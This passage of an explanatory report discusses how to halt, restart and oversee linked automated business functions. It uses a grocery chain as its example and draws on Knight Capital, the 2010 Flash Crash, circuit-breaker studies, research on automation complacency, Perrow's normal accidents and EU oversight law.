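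Zillow announced only the $304 million total, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from the model, how much from the decision to buy faster, and how much from delays. Barton told investors that the company could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, but that the business had to become much larger to make steady profits and would then put too much capital at risk. Opendoor, a rival that carried on, wrote down $573 million a year later. *One Year Later* (2022) argues that closing probably spared Zillow heavy further losses. This seems plausible, though nobody can observe how Zillow would have fared if it had stayed.

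### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-documented failures to stop an automated system come from automated trading. In one case, which involved no AI model, the US broker Knight Capital installed new code in 2012 on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, where a new type of order activated old code that no longer counted completed trades. The system sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes in response to 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013).

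Knight had warnings and limits, but neither could stop the system. Before the market opened, an internal program sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The screen for monitoring the firm's positions didn't display the limits, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading volume was high.

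Knight met none of the three conditions for tractable oversight. Staff could not quickly find the source of the error because the account held positions from several systems. They could not predict what an intervention would do, and when they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, they activated the old code there too. They had no rule for when to disconnect, so the technology team searched for the fault while the orders continued. Knight would have lost much less money by disconnecting first and investigating afterwards. A repair such as rolling back to an earlier version can spread the fault if the diagnosis is wrong.

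### A shared pause and many separate ones

During the crash of US markets on 6 May 2010, one halt worked while others did harm. The official report by the two US market regulators, whose summary appears in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), begins with a mutual fund selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts that tracked the S&P 500. The fund's software aimed to make its sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the software sold faster. Its own sales also helped raise the volume, creating a feedback loop.

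The futures exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price stabilised. The fund's software kept selling for about another six minutes as prices rose.

In the stock market, by contrast, many trading firms' systems each paused on their own. Each pause made sense for the firm, but with so many buyers gone, some shares traded at a penny. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they had to drop most securities. A grocer with separate stop rules for each function could have a similar problem if its ordering software stops while its markdown software keeps selling off the stock.

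A single recovery is weak evidence about how long a pause should last. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked but might be too short after major news.

Trading halts may also hasten the sell-offs they are meant to prevent, because traders who expect the market to close may rush to sell first. This is known as the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices swing more and trading rises as a market-wide halt approaches, making the halt more likely, and the paper's data supported the model. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found the opposite in 3,271 short interruptions on two European markets, where trading slowed as prices neared the threshold.

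The four US halts of March 2020 worked fairly well. Research by WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market, although prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed. China's halts in January 2016 failed to steady its market and delayed price adjustment, according to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. On balance, the evidence favours halts, but it doesn't establish when they prompt the selling they are meant to stop.

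Store managers might place extra orders before a stop takes effect, although ordering software with fixed rules will not. A manager who sees the surplus approaching 120 cases, and expects orders based on last year's figures to leave the shelves short, has a reason to order more by hand. The cap should therefore cover manual orders too.

### Restarting without a surge

Postponed decisions accumulate while the automation is stopped. Suppose a store sells 100 cases of tinned tomatoes a week and has enough stock to last through a two-week halt in ordering. On restart, software that makes up the whole shortfall at once orders 300 cases, 100 for the latest week's sales and 200 to restore the stock. If every store does this, the warehouse faces three times its normal work. Closing half of the remaining gap each week instead gives orders of 200, 150 and 125 cases in the first three weeks, and restarting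 the stores in groups spreads the work further.

The grocer should delete any orders that were waiting when the system stopped and calculate new ones. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), an agent-based simulation, illustrates the danger of keeping old orders. When the price limit moved before traders' old sell orders had expired, even more sell orders accumulated, at a range of prices.

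The order of the restart also matters. After the 2020 halts, the main US futures exchange began reopening share-index futures five minutes before the stock market so that stock traders would have a current price to work from (*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group*, 2021). The working group, which included exchanges and trading firms, judged that the halts had calmed the market without harm, but it was partly assessing its members' own rules. In the grocery chain, the forecast can restart first with no function acting on it, followed by ordering and staffing together, and then markdowns. The standard for restarting should be stricter than the limit for stopping, or the system may switch on and off repeatedly.

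Rehearsals find problems that a written plan doesn't show. In 2019, preparations for a test revealed that US exchanges had different plans for opening on the day after a full-day halt. They agreed on one procedure in March 2020 and tested it that September. The working group also wanted major trading firms to take part in at least one test a year and to confirm that they could process the halt and the restart, and send orders afterwards. A grocer could rehearse by running one region on the fallback for a quiet day.

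### Recent incidents

It is hard to find a well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which one AI output misdirected several business functions. The technology outages of November 2026 are not an example. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) attributes some of them to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found, and *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that the outages were probably unconnected. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because firms seldom publish their forecasting mistakes and a forecast that is 10% too high looks like ordinary waste in the accounts.

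### How much people can watch

A system with n functions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four functions have 6 pairs and ten have 45. If checking one pair takes 15 minutes a day, checking every pair takes an hour and a half for four functions and more than eleven hours for ten. Loops can also run through three functions, and ten functions contain 120 groups of three. The dependency map reduces the work because unlinked pairs need no check, and grouping related alarms reduces it further.

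People are also poor at watching a system that is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers do flight-simulation tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers were much worse at noticing the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they noticed failures well in both conditions. This suggests that giving the person who reviews the forecast time free of other tasks may matter more than giving them a better screen.

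An alert system can make people less observant. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid missed more events when it failed to prompt them. They also followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted other instruments they knew were accurate. The grocer can measure how observant its reviewers are by occasionally showing them a planted error that triggers no orders and recording how many catch it.

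Overriding a forecast too often can also do harm. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Large adjustments by staff tended to improve accuracy, unlike the small ones mentioned earlier. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests wishful thinking about sales. A sensible policy would be to discourage small overrides and ask for written evidence before anybody raises a forecast.

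These studies predate current AI systems, and none tested people overseeing several linked functions. That task is probably harder because the reviewer has to judge how an override will affect the other functions. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* leaves managers to check whether a model's assumptions fit the situation and to make exceptions, which is reasonable only if they have enough time and information.

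### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that better operators cannot prevent every accident in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It is tightly coupled when its steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to step in. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way that operators cannot understand soon enough. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

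Extra safeguards may not help, since each adds parts that can interact. Perrow also argued that these systems are hard to manage because their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, while their tight coupling requires fixed central procedures, and an organisation struggles to have both.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations replied that some organisations manage it. La Porte and Consolini's *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) described US air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which had run dangerous operations with very few serious failures. On a carrier, routine work follows the chain of command, but when the pace rises, authority moves to whoever has the relevant skill. Crews train constantly and check one another's work.

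Sagan (1993) tested both views in *The Limits of Safety*, a history of accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. Some of the safety measures had caused dangerous incidents. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a supporter can attribute a long safe record to luck or decide that the system was never complex enough for the theory to apply.

Both sides give the grocer useful advice, but Perrow's costs less to follow. An aircraft carrier's crew cannot slow down a landing plane, so it relies on a level of training that few retailers could afford. A grocer can loosen the coupling between its decisions by adding the buffers described earlier or by leaving out a link.

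### Who owns the loop, and what the law requires

Each team in the grocery chain can show that its own function works, so nobody is responsible for the loop unless the grocer appoints an owner. That person should maintain the dependency map, approve any change to a function's gain, and have the authority to stop every function without asking its team. The head of forecasting knows the model best but seldom has power over stores and warehouses, so an operations director is usually a better choice. The owner needs a deputy on duty whenever the software places orders, including at night.

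Giving someone formal responsibility achieves little by itself. US brokers that trade directly on exchanges must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. They must review those controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate five months before the failure. The SEC found that the certificate confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and that the firm's written list of controls left out important systems. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011, when one of its systems traded on test data, and had corrected that system without checking whether others had similar gaps.

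Most operational forecasting has no comparable rule. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The rule does not cover bread orders, but it might cover software that decides by itself which employees lose their shifts.

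The EU's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk. People overseeing these systems must be able to understand their limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on them, override their output and stop them. Employers and other users must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. High-risk uses include assigning work according to employees' behaviour or personal traits. A system that only calculates how many workers the warehouse needs would not normally qualify. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a firm has to check which date now applies to its system.
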